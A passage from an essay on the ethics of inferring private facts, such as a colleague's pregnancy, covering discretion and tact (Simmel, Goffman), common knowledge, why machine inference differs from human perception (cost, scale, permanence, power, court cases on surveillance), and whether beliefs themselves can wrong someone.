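A developer could try to extend the guarantee to a user's message, but then the system would have to respond in almost the same way whatever she wrote. At an ε of 0.1, its responses to a question about running would be almost the same as its responses to a question about tax. The guarantee suits a census table, which is still useful without any one resident's data, but a chatbot's response has to depend on what its user writes.

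Some researchers combine differential privacy with contextual integrity, so that the rules also cover who is asking and why. *PIMENTO* (Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) describes a system for answering questions about a hospital's written notes, such as how many patients got worse after starting a new HIV drug. A language model translates the hospital's privacy policy into database rules, which staff can check. These rules let a researcher on an approved HIV study ask the question, but not a budget analyst. The system can then add noise to the answer, so that even the researcher can't tell whether a particular patient is in the count.

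Sadia and colleagues also propose *contextual differential privacy*, which treats the records that a person is already entitled to see as public and protects only the rest. This can make answers more accurate because fewer records have to be masked with noise. Their description of differential privacy as the guarantee for "what may be inferred" is too broad. An approved researcher could learn from a noisy count that the drug makes many patients worse, then meet someone who mentions taking it and infer something about his health, even if he had never been a patient at that hospital.

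## Civil inattention and tact: how people handle what they notice

No amount of noise in a published table will stop a colleague from noticing that Ana no longer drinks. People draw private conclusions about one another all the time, and they could hardly live or work together if they didn't. They manage this largely through manners, which govern how closely they look at one another and what they do with what they notice.

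### Simmel on discretion

The German sociologist Georg Simmel gave a classic account of these manners in *The Sociology of Secrecy and of Secret Societies* (1906). He argues that every relationship requires people to know some things about each other and to be ignorant of others. A merchant selling grain needs to know only whether the buyer can pay, but he must learn about a business partner's morals and temperament before taking him on. Simmel thought that modern life was making more relationships like the grain sale. Target did the opposite when it set out to learn whether a customer was pregnant, although it could sell her lotion knowing only that her card worked.

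According to Simmel, a discreet person respects others' secrets and also avoids learning anything else they don't choose to reveal. He contrasts this with another rule people apply to one another, that whatever a person doesn't conceal is open to others. The two rules conflict over Ana's glass of water. She drinks it in plain view, so under the rule about concealment a colleague may wonder about it as much as he likes. Discretion requires him not to, because she hasn't told him what it means.

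Simmel observes that people generally think they have a right to know whatever they can work out by watching and thinking, without illegal means. He rejects this view, which is close to Mainz's Inference Principle. He thinks seizing on every unguarded word, or on a blush at the mention of a name, can be as wrong as listening at keyholes or reading strangers' letters, because people have a kind of "spiritual private property" and prying into it violates the person.

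He then makes two large concessions. Perceptive people often can't help what they learn, because they draw the conclusion before they can stop themselves. The people they observe may even reveal a secret by trying too hard to guard it, as some simulated users did by refusing to discuss health insurance. Simmel also thinks that some people have a right to investigate. For example, a superintendent deciding whether to promote a subordinate may piece together anything relevant to the decision. That exception would let Ana's manager work out that she is pregnant before deciding on her promotion, which is what Ana has reason to fear. Simmel offers no general rule for drawing the boundary and leaves it to each person's judgment, so the manager would decide how far to pry.

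### Five restraints

Simmel treats discretion mainly as restraint in finding things out, which is often where people have the least control. But someone who has already guessed a secret can still hold back in other ways. Suppose Ana's colleague Leo notices at Friday drinks that she has switched to water.

| Restraint | What Leo refrains from doing | What this protects |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking closely | Checking her glass every Friday | Her ease in company |
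| Not pursuing the thought | Searching her posts for confirmation | The secret, while he only suspects it |
| Not showing that he knows | Asking when the baby is due | Her choice of when to tell him |
| Not acting on it | Steering a big project to someone else | Her prospects at work |
| Not passing it on | Mentioning it to their manager | Her choice of whom else to tell |

In *Behavior in Public Places* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman called the habit of not looking closely *civil inattention*. In Hirschauer's retelling in *On Doing Being a Stranger* (2005), two strangers approaching each other on a pavement exchange a quick, open glance at a distance, lower their eyes, and look up again only as they pass. The glance matters as much as the looking away, because it acknowledges the other person without inviting contact or showing hostility. Hirschauer studies the same behaviour in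 lifts, where strangers have to keep it up for twenty seconds instead of one. People don't follow the pattern strictly. When researchers' assistants rode in lifts with lone passengers, about half looked at them briefly and then avoided further eye contact, while 35 percent stole another glance or two.

People extend similar courtesies to those they can overhear. In *The Presentation of Self*, Goffman gives the example of diners in neighbouring restaurant booths, who can hear each other but are expected not to listen. People who know that strangers can hear them should, in turn, leave out anything that would make it too hard not to listen. The rules vary between societies. On the Shetland island where Goffman did fieldwork, anyone who came across people at work was expected to join in, whereas middle-class people elsewhere in Britain and in America were supposed to mind their own business.

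Leo may be unable to avoid his first thought about Ana's glass, but he can decide whether to pursue it. Suppose that 2 percent of the women at Friday drinks are pregnant, that all of them have stopped drinking, and that one in twenty of the others has recently stopped for another reason. Ana's glass of water multiplies the odds that she is pregnant by 20, which raises the probability to 29 percent. If Leo drops the matter there, his suspicion is probably wrong. If he goes home and finds her post asking about gentler routes, and pregnant women are ten times as likely as the others to ask that, the probability rises to 80 percent. He chose to read her posts, so Simmel's excuse for involuntary conclusions applies only to his first thought.

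If Leo congratulated Ana when the chance that she was pregnant was 29 percent, he would be wrong about seven times in ten. By keeping quiet, he also protects a woman who isn't pregnant, who might otherwise have to explain that she is taking antibiotics or that her drinking had become a problem.

Someone can respect one restraint while breaking another. An office gossip who tells everybody except Ana hides what he knows from her, but he still takes away her choice of whom to tell and lets other people combine his clue with their own. Acting on a guess, however, can be tactful. Leo might order a round of soft drinks so that Ana's glass doesn't stand out. The restraint on acting is therefore best understood as a restraint on using the fact against her.

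### Knowing something and saying it aloud

Suppose Ana is pregnant and Leo has worked it out. At first she has no idea that he knows. Then she sees him look at her glass and realises he has guessed, though he doesn't realise that she saw him. The following week somebody offers her wine, her eyes meet Leo's, and each can see that the other knows. Finally, he might ask, "When are you due?"

Each of these moments changes what they know about each other, although the fact of the pregnancy stays the same. Philosophers call a fact *common* or *joint knowledge* between two people when both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Nobody can think through an endless series. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, propose that people keep track of a few layers and otherwise treat an event that everyone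 witnesses as enough to establish common knowledge. In their two studies, participants inferred unlimited mutual understanding from public events, though they sometimes went too far or confused who knew what. Ana and Leo could make a similar mistake about what a shared glance meant.

In *From Game Theory to Gossip*, the psychologist Steven Pinker illustrates the distinction with Hans Christian Andersen's story of the naked emperor. The boy who shouted that the emperor was naked told the crowd nothing they couldn't see. But now they all knew that everyone else knew it too, and they could laugh at the emperor together.

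The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes an experiment suggesting that this difference affects what people do. Participants decided whether to coordinate with a butcher over hot dogs, without knowing whether it would be profitable. About 90 percent chose to coordinate when they and the butcher had common knowledge of the going price, compared with just under half when they had only shared knowledge. The experiment concerned profit rather than embarrassment, so it is only indirect evidence about secrets between colleagues.

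Inference is a particularly poor way to establish common knowledge. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* describes a man who privately knows that an acquaintance is from New Zealand and concludes that she can name its prime minister. She can't tell that he has drawn this conclusion, because she doesn't know that he knows where she is from. If she tells him, both of them can take the conclusion for granted. In the same way, if Ana announced her pregnancy, she and Leo could both assume that she would soon take leave. As long as Leo has only guessed that she is pregnant, he can't mention her leave without revealing his guess.

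Pinker argues in *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows* that relationships depend on what is common knowledge, which blunt statements create and polite euphemisms don't. This explains part of what changes when Leo speaks. If Ana only suspected that Leo knew, his question would remove her doubt, and she could no longer pretend that he didn't know. But the theory explains less if their eyes have already met and neither has any doubt left.

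The philosopher Thomas Nagel considers cases of this kind in his essay "Concealment and Exposure" (1998). In one, a critic meets an author at a party shortly after publishing a bad review of the author's latest book. Both are thinking about the review, but they talk stiffly about real estate. In another, from Henry James's novel *The Golden Bowl*, Maggie lets her husband see a broken bowl, and he realizes from it that she knows about his affair, but they don't discuss it.

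Nagel's explanation is that once a fact is acknowledged, people have to respond to it together. If Leo asks when the baby is due, Ana must confirm it, lie or refuse to answer. If she confirms it, he must congratulate her, and a manager who overhears may feel obliged to start planning for her absence. If nobody says anything, Ana and Leo can go on discussing their deadline, and when she announces the news six weeks later, he can act surprised. Nagel's account fits this last stage better than Pinker's does, because Leo's question adds little to what either of them knows but greatly changes what they must do.

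### When tact protects the wrong person

The same habits can protect people who do serious harm. In *The Structure of Open Secrets*, Berstler examines a scene from *The Assistant*, a film about a company much like film producer Harvey Weinstein's. A young assistant tries to report that her boss has hired a woman in order to have sex with her. The man from human resources pretends not to understand, then dismisses her complaint. As she leaves, he tells her not to worry because she isn't her boss's type, which shows that he had understood her from the start.

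Berstler calls a fact an *open secret* when a group jointly knows it, a social norm forbids them to acknowledge it, and they may not acknowledge the norm either. In another of her examples, a mother and son repeatedly come home to find the father passed out among empty bottles. Throughout the boy's childhood, they clean up around him and never mention it. The rule is hard for them to change because neither can admit to following it. In MIT's *Why open secrets are a big problem*, Berstler says that leaving things unacknowledged can be productive, but she argues that open secrecy norms are often "moral disasters". The sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel also warns of lasting harm to individuals and groups in *The Elephant in the Room* (2006). When he gave a talk on such silences at a conference his own department hosted, about a dozen colleagues came, and only two mentioned it to him afterwards.

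Nagel's essay shows how far a defence of reticence can go. When Clarence Thomas was a nominee to the US Supreme Court, Anita Hill testified that he had sexually harassed her, which he denied. Nagel was sure her account was true, but he thought it wrong to challenge the nomination on that basis because he considered such conduct irrelevant to the job. Many people would reply that how a man treats a woman who works for him is very relevant to whether he should be a judge. Nagel's convention would have protected Thomas and harmed Hill. By contrast, if Leo keeps quiet about Ana's pregnancy, his silence protects her and does little harm to anyone else.

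Tact can also leave someone without help. The conventions Goffman describes allow for emergencies, so people may step in when a driver breaks down or a baby left alone starts to scream. But many needs are less obvious. Suppose Ana's job involves a solvent that can harm a fetus, and Leo doubts she knows about the risk. He has a good reason to speak, and he can still be discreet. He could tell Ana alone, or mention the solvent's risks to everyone who uses it so that she wouldn't have to confirm anything. Samaritans Radar made the mistake of alerting a distressed person's followers instead of the person.

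### Silence from a system

Goffman describes how English households in the eighteenth century adopted the dumb-waiter because their servants listened at dinner and repeated what they heard. Servants stocked its tiered shelves with food and drink, then left the room. One guest wrote that her conversation no longer had to be "disagreeably guarded". The dumb-waiter gave the diners privacy because it couldn't hear them. A chatbot that infers facts from what people type is more like the servants, although people may be as unguarded with it as the diners were around the dumb-waiter.

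Civil inattention doesn't transfer easily to software, because it begins with a glance that the other person can see. When a shop's model scored Ana's purchases, she saw no sign that anyone had taken an interest. A closer comparison is Goffman's *service specialists*, such as accountants, dentists and lawyers. They learn their clients' secrets without revealing comparable secrets of their own, and Goffman thinks this explains why professional ethics often require discretion. He also describes janitors, who use ordinary traces they come across at work to infer what the tenants drink, which bills go unpaid, and whether a woman is menstruating.

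Goffman notes that specialists can exploit what they know. Law and professional ethics often prevent outright blackmail, but they frequently don't stop a specialist from delicately requesting small concessions. A company with a pregnancy score can benefit without requesting anything. It can show Ana a higher price for prenatal vitamins, and she may never find out that other customers pay less.

That is why a company's silence can be quite different from Leo's, even when it looks like the same restraint. Leo keeps quiet and doesn't use the fact against her. Target's silence was concealment rather than tact, because in Duhigg's account it hid its baby offers among advertisements for lawn mowers so that it could go on using its guesses.

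One way to tell the two apart is to ask how Ana would react if she found out. If she learned in June that Leo had guessed in April and waited for her to tell him, she would probably be grateful. If she learned that her employer's software had ranked her lower for promotion because of a suspected pregnancy, she would be angry, partly because the silence had kept her from objecting. The test distinguishes silence that leaves Ana free to act from silence that works only as long as she doesn't know. It is imperfect, since some people would resent even Leo's kindness and others would be glad of Target's coupons.

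This doesn't mean that a system should announce everything it infers. If a shopping site showed Ana cribs on a screen she shares with her family, it would reveal its inference to them too. The evidence on how people react is thin. Duhigg doesn't say how many women disliked the mailings. People who tried the Priva-See app were uncomfortable with some inferences even when the inferences were true. These sources show that revealing an inference can upset people, but they don't show that people would rather not know, because neither compares people who learned of an inference with people from whom a company hid one.

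A developer could learn from Leo's remark about the solvent. If Ana asks a chatbot for gentler running routes, it could suggest some and add, as it would for anyone who asked, that the advice is different for people who are injured or pregnant. She would get the information she needs without confirming anything. But if the company also saved "probably pregnant" to her profile and used it to sell advertising, the polite answer would help hide what the company had inferred, as the lawn mowers in Target's ads did.

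## Why a perceptive person may infer what a machine perhaps may not

Tactful people are careful with what they notice, but tact rarely requires them not to notice it. Suppose a doctor on a train sees that the man opposite hardly blinks, and that one hand trembles in his lap until he reaches for his bag. She thinks he probably has Parkinson's disease, feels sorry for him and goes back to her book. Few people would say she has wronged him, even if he has told nobody about it.

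Suppose a camera above the door films the same man, and software draws the same conclusion from the same signs. Many people would object. The evidence and conclusion are the same, so something else must explain the objection. One way to look for it is to imagine the doctor with each of the machine's features in turn.

| Difference | The doctor with one thing changed |
|---|---|
| Number of people | She notices illness in thousands of strangers over thirty years of commuting |
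| Cost per person | Each diagnosis takes her no effort at all |
| Permanence | She writes every diagnosis in a notebook |
| Ease of passing it on | She sends the man's photo and diagnosis to his employer |
| Foreseeability | She spots lung disease from the shape of his fingertips, a sign he has never heard of |
| Being observed in turn | She watches him from behind a one-way mirror |
| Power | She decides whether he gets life insurance |

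If she is still innocent after a change, that feature can't be enough to make the software's inference wrong.

### Is the machine simply a better judge?

Skill might also belong in the table. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared a computer model's judgments of people with those of their friends. More than 86,000 Facebook users took a 100-question personality test. A model predicted their scores from their Likes, and friends of some of them described them on a ten-question form. On average, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with people's own answers, against 0.49 for the friends' descriptions. The average user had 227 Likes, and the model needed about 10 to do better than a colleague, 70 for a friend or flatmate, 150 for a relative and 300 for a spouse.

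The comparison favoured the computer because the model had learned from thousands of people's test answers, while the friends had no such training. It also treated each person's self-description as the correct answer, so a friend who saw through someone's vanity would have counted as wrong.

Later systems didn't need the training. Peters and Matz (2024), in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 people's Facebook posts and found an average correlation of 0.29 between the models' inferences and those people's test scores. That is well below what the friends achieved in 2015, although the two studies aren't directly comparable. When Chen and colleagues compared their profiling agent with doctoral students, its advantage was in quantity rather than accuracy. All these models are now old, and newer ones may well be more accurate.

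Skill doesn't explain the objection to the camera, because nobody blames the doctor for understanding a tremor far better than the man's own brother does.

### What watching used to cost

American judges have thought hard about how the effort of finding information affects privacy. The U.S. Supreme Court's *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989) made the phrase *practical obscurity* famous. The FBI held criminal histories on more than 24 million people. A journalist and a press-freedom group asked for any matters of public record in the history of one businessman, Charles Medico. They argued that he had almost no privacy interest in events that had already been public.

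The Court disagreed. It saw a "vast difference" between a computerised summary in one place and records that someone might find by searching courthouses, archives and police stations across the country. It added that nobody would have needed to ask the FBI for the summaries if they had been freely available. The ruling interprets a freedom-of-information law, and the Court noted that what the Constitution protects is a separate question.

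That question came up in the U.S. Supreme Court's *US v. Jones* (2012). Without a valid warrant, police had attached a GPS device to the car of Antoine Jones, a suspected drug trafficker, and tracked the car for 28 days. All nine justices thought this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The majority relied on the physical act of attaching the device. Justice Alito, writing for four justices, thought the length of the tracking mattered much more. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks took a large team, so police did it only in unusually important cases.

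Justice Sotomayor joined the majority and wrote separately about what police could infer. A record of someone's journeys shows visits to a psychiatrist, a mosque or a union meeting. She worried that the government could learn people's beliefs and sexual habits from such records "more or less at will".

Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, had already given a general account of this kind of protection. It distinguishes explicit constraints, such as a fence built to keep people out, from *latent structural constraints*, which are difficulties that prevent something without being designed to. For example, the work of reading thousands of pages of paper court files kept people's financial details hidden. While such a constraint lasts, it can protect people better than a law, since a law usually only threatens a penalty afterwards. But a new technology can remove it abruptly. Surden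 calls this a *rights-shift*, because people lose a protection as surely as if lawmakers had repealed it.

*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) calculates what it would cost federal agents to track a suspect around the clock for 28 days.

| Method | Cost per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50 | $33,600 |
| Five cars, followed covertly | $275 | $184,800 |
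| One car with a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from the phone company Sprint | $0.04 | $30 |

By these figures, covert pursuit by car costs 770 times as much as GPS tracking. Bankston and Soltani propose that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less. They admit the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary.

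Their figures leave out the cost of reviewing and using the data. In 2014, somebody still had to look through a month of coordinates to notice that the car stopped at a clinic every Thursday. AI reduces that cost too, and an agent can now profile a person for a few dollars.

Methods that take little effort also spread quickly. A *geofence warrant* requires a company to identify the phones that were near a crime. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

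Justice Scalia, writing for the majority in *Jones*, gave the best reply to the argument from cost. The Court's earlier cases suggested that a large team of agents could lawfully have watched Jones drive for four weeks, so it was unclear why doing so cheaply would be worse. The example of the doctor supports his point, since her glance costs even less than a GPS device and wrongs nobody.

A low cost doesn't make an inference wrong, but a high cost used to make people find a good reason before they started. A police force that has to spend $184,800 chooses its suspect carefully. For $240 it can act on a hunch, and for almost nothing it can follow everybody. Cost was a crude substitute for a rule that required a reason. It stopped useful investigations as well as abusive ones, and it did little to stop anyone rich or determined.

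### If one is permissible, why not a million?

Over thirty years of commuting, the doctor may have noticed illness in thousands of strangers, and she still seems to have done nothing wrong. If one such inference wrongs nobody, a million of them would seem to wrong nobody either.

This argument is good when each inference concerns a different person, but weaker when they all concern the same person. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom adds an imperceptible amount of pain to each of a thousand victims. Together they cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because of what it does together with other acts. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) makes the related complaint that lawmakers tend to target large invasions of privacy and let small ones pass, while cameras and sensors on doorbells, glasses and watches keep adding more of them.

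Inferences about one person also support one another, as the clues about Ana did. The Court made a similar point in *Reporters Committee*: a compilation can affect privacy more than the same pieces of information do separately.

It is hard to say how many inferences would be too many. In *Chatrie*, the government argued that police had obtained too little location data, about two hours' worth, to have conducted a search. The Court answered that Fourth Amendment protection has never applied only when an intrusion "goes too far". A threshold would also give police a reason to stay just below it. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2023), in *Search and Seizure Budgets*, instead suggest a legal cap on the number of searches and seizures in a given period. The cap would make police choose their targets, as high costs once did, without implying that any single search is wrong.

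Now suppose the software draws just one conclusion about each of a million passengers. Parfit's example doesn't apply, because each passenger is the subject of only one conclusion. The number still matters, because one organisation holds all the conclusions and passengers can't avoid being observed. A million doctors who each noticed one sick stranger would make as many inferences, but they couldn't sort the million strangers by illness, as a company can. A man who notices a doctor watching him can also change seats, which won't help if there is a camera in every carriage.

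### Notebooks and copies

Most people would feel uneasy about the doctor's notebook. Keeping a conclusion isn't wrong in itself, since she already does that in her memory, but a notebook lasts longer and other people can read it. In *Reporters Committee*, the Court worried that computers keep what people would otherwise have forgotten, since the FBI normally held criminal histories until their subjects turned 80. Chen and colleagues found cases in which AI search tools still showed profiles, some with phone numbers, built from posts people had deleted.

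A stored conclusion can also go out of date. If Ana miscarries, "probably pregnant" may stay in her file, and she may get advertisements for cots in the month when she would have given birth. Stored data can become more revealing too, as old receipts did once Pole had built his model. But these objections don't apply to a doctor who burns her notebook every evening, or to a program that deletes its results at once.

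Passing the conclusion on is also a separate act from drawing it. If the doctor tells her husband that she saw a man with Parkinson's on the train, she does the man no harm, because her husband doesn't know who he is. If she sends the photo and diagnosis to the man's employer, she clearly wrongs him, but she does so by telling the employer. A computer system makes this easier because it can attach a name to a conclusion and send it anywhere. The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies* describes how Flock Safety scans twenty billion vehicles a month, combines the results in a national database and sends alerts to armed officers within seconds. After one such alert, police arrested a man named Upchurch, who later reached a $35,000 settlement with the arresting officer. The judge who approved the settlement reportedly blamed Flock.

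### Foreseeing the conclusion and looking back

People can often foresee what a stranger will conclude about them. Solove gives the example of inferring someone's religion from what they eat and wear, which humans can do crudely and AI can do more precisely. He thinks AI differs most from humans when it finds patterns they don't see.

But some human inferences are just as surprising. The man on the train doesn't know that the shape of his fingertips can indicate lung disease, but the doctor doesn't wrong him by noticing. It may help that he knows roughly what doctors are like. There aren't many of them, they look at bodies, and they usually keep what they see to themselves. He has no comparable idea of what a camera can infer from his walk, or who will get the result.

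This difference concerns the inference itself, unlike those involving the notebook and the email. It depends on which conclusions someone can draw from which traces, and it remains even if the software deletes the result immediately. On Marmor's account, the man can't control how he presents himself if he doesn't know what he is presenting.

It also matters whether he can see the observer. On the train, he can see the doctor looking, and he can hide his hand, turn away or ask whether she is a doctor. If she studied him through a one-way mirror, he could do none of these things, and most people would think she was spying on him even if she kept no notes. This is the clearest case in which one of the machine's features makes a human's conduct look wrong. But the wrong lies in the watching. Her reasoning is hidden from him either way, since nobody can see anybody else think, and she could glance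 at him openly and work out the diagnosis that night.

Telling people about the camera would only partly solve this. *The Death of Privacy?* points out that people behave differently when they know someone may be watching, even if the observer seldom looks. A passenger who knows about the camera may keep his hand in his pocket for the whole journey.

### Power

Suppose the doctor works for an insurer, and the next morning she recognises the man's photo in an application for life insurance. She did nothing wrong on the train, but she now has a reason to set aside what she noticed or give the file to a colleague, because the man never agreed to be medically examined on the train. If she had taken the train to examine applicants, she would have been spying on them for her employer.

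So power can change both what she may do with a conclusion and whether she may look for one. This is equally true for a human and a machine. But a stranger on a train rarely has any power over the person opposite, while an organisation that can afford a camera in every carriage often does.

*The Death of Privacy?* goes further, arguing that the mere ability to collect information gives the observer power. Simon, in *Rethinking Privacy*, is more sceptical of arguments from possible abuse. Critics warn that surveillance will lead to mistakes, excessive enforcement of minor laws and illegitimate uses, but Simon replies that people could make such slippery-slope arguments against almost any kind of law enforcement. That is a fair reply to someone who wants to ban a useful system merely because an official might misuse it. It is a weaker defence of an insurer's camera, because the insurer would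 be using the diagnosis as intended when it raised the man's premium.

### A doctor with smart glasses

The contrast between people and machines also fails when a person uses AI. The doctor on the train might wear glasses with a camera and a language model that suggests "possible Parkinson's" to her. If the glasses keep no record of the man, they do little more than a good textbook would. But if they also find his name, save a file and share it with her employer, her use of them has most of the features that made the camera objectionable, even though a person is involved.

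A gifted detective poses the same privacy problem as a machine that infers intimate facts. Sherlock Holmes can draw conclusions that his subjects could never foresee, and people would have good reason to fear him if he also kept files on them and worked for the government.

Conversely, a program can have none of these features. Software on the man's own phone might notice his tremor and tell only him. In July 2025, Google moved its users' location histories from its servers to their own devices, and it told the Court in *Chatrie* that it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Google's engineers had in effect deliberately restored a structural constraint, because nobody can search all the histories at once when they are spread over hundreds of millions of phones.

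### Software that nobody reads

Some people think software may intrude less than a person would. The American judge Richard Posner argued in the Washington Post in 2005 that machines can't invade privacy merely by collecting and processing data, because "a computer is not a sentient being". He added that having computers sift communications keeps most of them from being read by any intelligence officer.

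The philosopher Kevin Macnish reached a similar conclusion in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (2018), using a version of the access account. Like Blaauw, he thinks a diary nobody opens is still private, even if its owner has lost control of it. By this reasoning, a program that scans a million passengers and shows a nurse three names reduces the privacy of at most three people, and a neighbour who watches one family through the curtains may reduce privacy more.

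The argument is convincing for something like a spam filter, which processes everybody's email without making anyone feel exposed. It is less convincing when a program acts on its conclusions, as it might with Ana's unread pregnancy score. Macnish thinks mass collection can still be wrong for other reasons, such as the danger that those who hold the data will abuse their power. If he is right, the man on the train may still have a complaint about the camera, but it is about power rather than privacy.

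Posner was more cautious about police tracking. In a 2007 opinion that Bankston and Soltani quote, he wrote that new technologies make "wholesale surveillance" possible. He thought it too early to rule that tracking every car could raise no constitutional question just because it was an efficient alternative to "hiring another 10 million police officers". This is compatible with his earlier view, because a computer that sifts data may harm nobody until someone looks and still make looking very easy.

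### A principle, or a side effect of human limits?

Of the seven differences, only foreseeability directly concerns the inference itself, though number does too when many inferences about one person reinforce one another. Permanence and copying concern what happens to a conclusion once someone has reached it. Visibility concerns how an observer gathers evidence, cost affects whom they choose to watch, and power concerns what they can do with the answer. Someone can therefore object to the camera without claiming that software may never reach a conclusion that a doctor may reach.

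But a company could hardly use the doctor's example to defend the camera. The doctor is innocent largely because she does nothing with her conclusion, and that is the kind of inference people permit. Companies rarely make it, because a company that stored nothing, told nobody and never acted on the result would have no reason to pay for the camera.

People may never have decided to grant that permission. Surden argues that societies often rely on structural constraints without deliberating, because the available technology prevents the unwanted conduct. If so, the absence of a law against an inference doesn't show that anyone chose to allow it. Lawmakers had little reason to ask whether someone might diagnose every railway passenger when nobody could.

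Yet some people could always infer more than others, and there are older rules for them. The Hippocratic oath requires doctors to keep quiet about private things they see or hear, even outside their practice, but it doesn't forbid them to notice. There is a good reason to allow noticing, whatever the limits of human ability. As Simmel conceded, perceptive people often can't help what they conclude, and a rule against it would interfere with their own minds.

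That reason is a sound principle, but it does little to justify letting a camera make the same inferences. A rule that stopped a railway company from running diagnostic software would still leave its employees free to think what they liked about the passengers. So Mainz's examples of Tom and Tim don't show that a company may use software to make similar inferences.

Scientists are a harder case, because a ban on certain analyses would restrict their freedom to investigate as well as their use of a machine. But a law can be more precise than the practical constraint it replaces. In 2007, Surden gave the example of sequencing someone's DNA without permission to find out which diseases they were likely to get. This was then too expensive to do widely, but the expense also limited sequencing that patients wanted. A law can forbid sequencing without permission while still allowing patients to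 have their own DNA sequenced.

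## From not collecting to not inferring: where the duty could fall

If lawmakers wanted to replace the protection that effort and expense used to give people like Ana, they would have to decide which act to restrain. Between the day she buys a bottle of lotion and the day she receives a coupon for a cot, a shop collects data on her purchases, trains a model, infers that she is pregnant, keeps the result, uses it, and sometimes discloses it to others. A duty could apply at any of these six stages.

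| Stage | What a duty would forbid in Ana's case | What it would protect | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Linking purchases to her store card | Anything the shop could infer from them | Discounts, easy refunds, safety recalls |
| Training | Building a pregnancy model from the baby-shower registry | Every customer the shop might have scored | Research on what pregnant women need |
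| Inferring | Running the model on her purchases | Her secret, even from the shop | Useful offers and warnings |
| Keeping | Storing "probably pregnant" in her file | Her secret, from hackers and from later managers | A record she could inspect and challenge |
| Using | Choosing her offers or prices by her score | Her money and her prospects | Some sales, and some offers she would like |
| Disclosing | Selling the list, or posting coupons her family might see | Her choice of whom else to tell | Income for the shop, little for Ana |

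A duty at an early stage protects more, but it also forbids more harmless activity. If the shop never links purchases to Ana, it can't work out from them that she is pregnant or diabetic, but it also can't warn her that her supplements contain lead. A duty at a late stage forbids less, but Ana must trust a company that already knows or suspects her secret.

Even if a ban on training kept the shop from using the registry, the shop could still give Ana's receipts to a general-purpose language model, which learned about pregnancy from public text.

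A duty at the inferring stage matches Ana's complaint most closely, because that is where the shop uses what she gave it to work out what she kept back. It is also the most controversial of the six, because people normally draw conclusions in their own heads.

### Wronging someone by a belief

A *doxastic duty* is a duty about which beliefs to form or avoid forming. Leo can have such a duty to Ana only if he can wrong her just by concluding that she is pregnant.

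Basu and Schroeder (2018), in *Doxastic Wronging*, use an example to defend the idea that a belief can wrong someone. A man who has struggled with alcohol has been sober for eight months. At a reception he resists the wine, but another guest spills some on his sleeve. When he gets home, his wife smells it, and he can see from her eyes that she thinks he has been drinking. He understands why, but it still hurts. If she apologised for the look, or for not asking first, but went on believing it, he would find the apology hollow. Basu and Schroeder conclude that she wronged him by the belief itself, apart from anything she did before or after forming it.

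The example doesn't fit Ana very well, because the husband wants his wife to give up a false belief that insults him, whereas Leo's belief is true and no insult. Crawford's account in *Wronging in Believing* suits privacy better because it depends on how a person reached the belief. On this account, a belief can wrong someone when it comes from an inference that relies on a principle to which others would have weighty enough objections. Ana could object to the principle "whenever a woman stops drinking, work out whether she is pregnant", but hardly to "if a colleague tells you she is pregnant, believe her".

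Munch applies the idea directly to privacy in "How Privacy Rights Engender Direct Doxastic Duties". He argues that whatever justifies the right to privacy can also give people a duty to suspend judgment about one another's private affairs. If, as Marmor thinks, the right protects Ana's control over how she presents herself, Leo's conclusion weakens that control whether he read her diary or noticed her glass of water. It would then be odd if the right applied only to how he gathers evidence. Munch admits that his argument relies on some controversial claims about belief, and that a reader who finds the conclusion excessive could take it as a reason to revise the account of privacy that led to it.

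Suspending judgment may also protect Ana less than it seems. After reading her posts, Leo put the chance that she is pregnant at 80 percent. He can decline to settle the question, but he can't honestly go back to 2 percent. Munch himself thinks a high credence can diminish someone's privacy.

Another difficulty is that Leo's belief may be well supported. People don't usually wrong anyone by doing what they have adequate justification to do, and good evidence seems to justify a belief. Basu and Schroeder answer that moral considerations help determine what it is rational to believe. One way to develop this is to require more evidence for a belief that would hurt someone. That helps the husband, whose wife should have waited for more evidence than a smell. But it could make things worse for Ana, because Leo could meet the higher standard by reading more of her posts.

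Enoch and Spectre (2021), in *There is no such thing as doxastic wrongdoing*, reject the idea that a belief can itself be a moral wrong. They divide its defenders into those who think a belief can be morally wrong even when the evidence permits it and those who deny this, and argue that both positions fail. A duty not to believe a well-supported truth about Ana would require the first position. But Enoch and Spectre allow that a wife may owe her husband a hearing before she makes up her mind, or more care in gathering evidence. Those duties govern how people investigate, which may be all that a duty of privacy needs to govern.

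### Can people help what they conclude?

The most familiar objection to doxastic duties is that people can't choose what to believe. Someone who sees rain through the window can't decide to believe that it is dry. Basu and Schroeder illustrate this objection by comparing beliefs to tornadoes. A tornado that flattens one house and spares the rest of the street harms the owner but doesn't wrong him, because it has no control over its path. *How can beliefs wrong* (2020), which is sympathetic to the idea that beliefs can wrong people, grants that "there is something to this".

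Persson and Savulescu (2022), in *The Impossibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, take the objection furthest. They define a right to privacy as a right that others not acquire certain information, and argue that nobody can have such a right. In their view, rights apply only to what people do, and acquiring information is something that happens to a person, like feeling fear. A passer-by who comes across somebody lying naked in the street does nothing wrong by seeing the body. He may well do wrong if he stands there staring, but the wrong is the act of staring, regardless of how much he learns from it.

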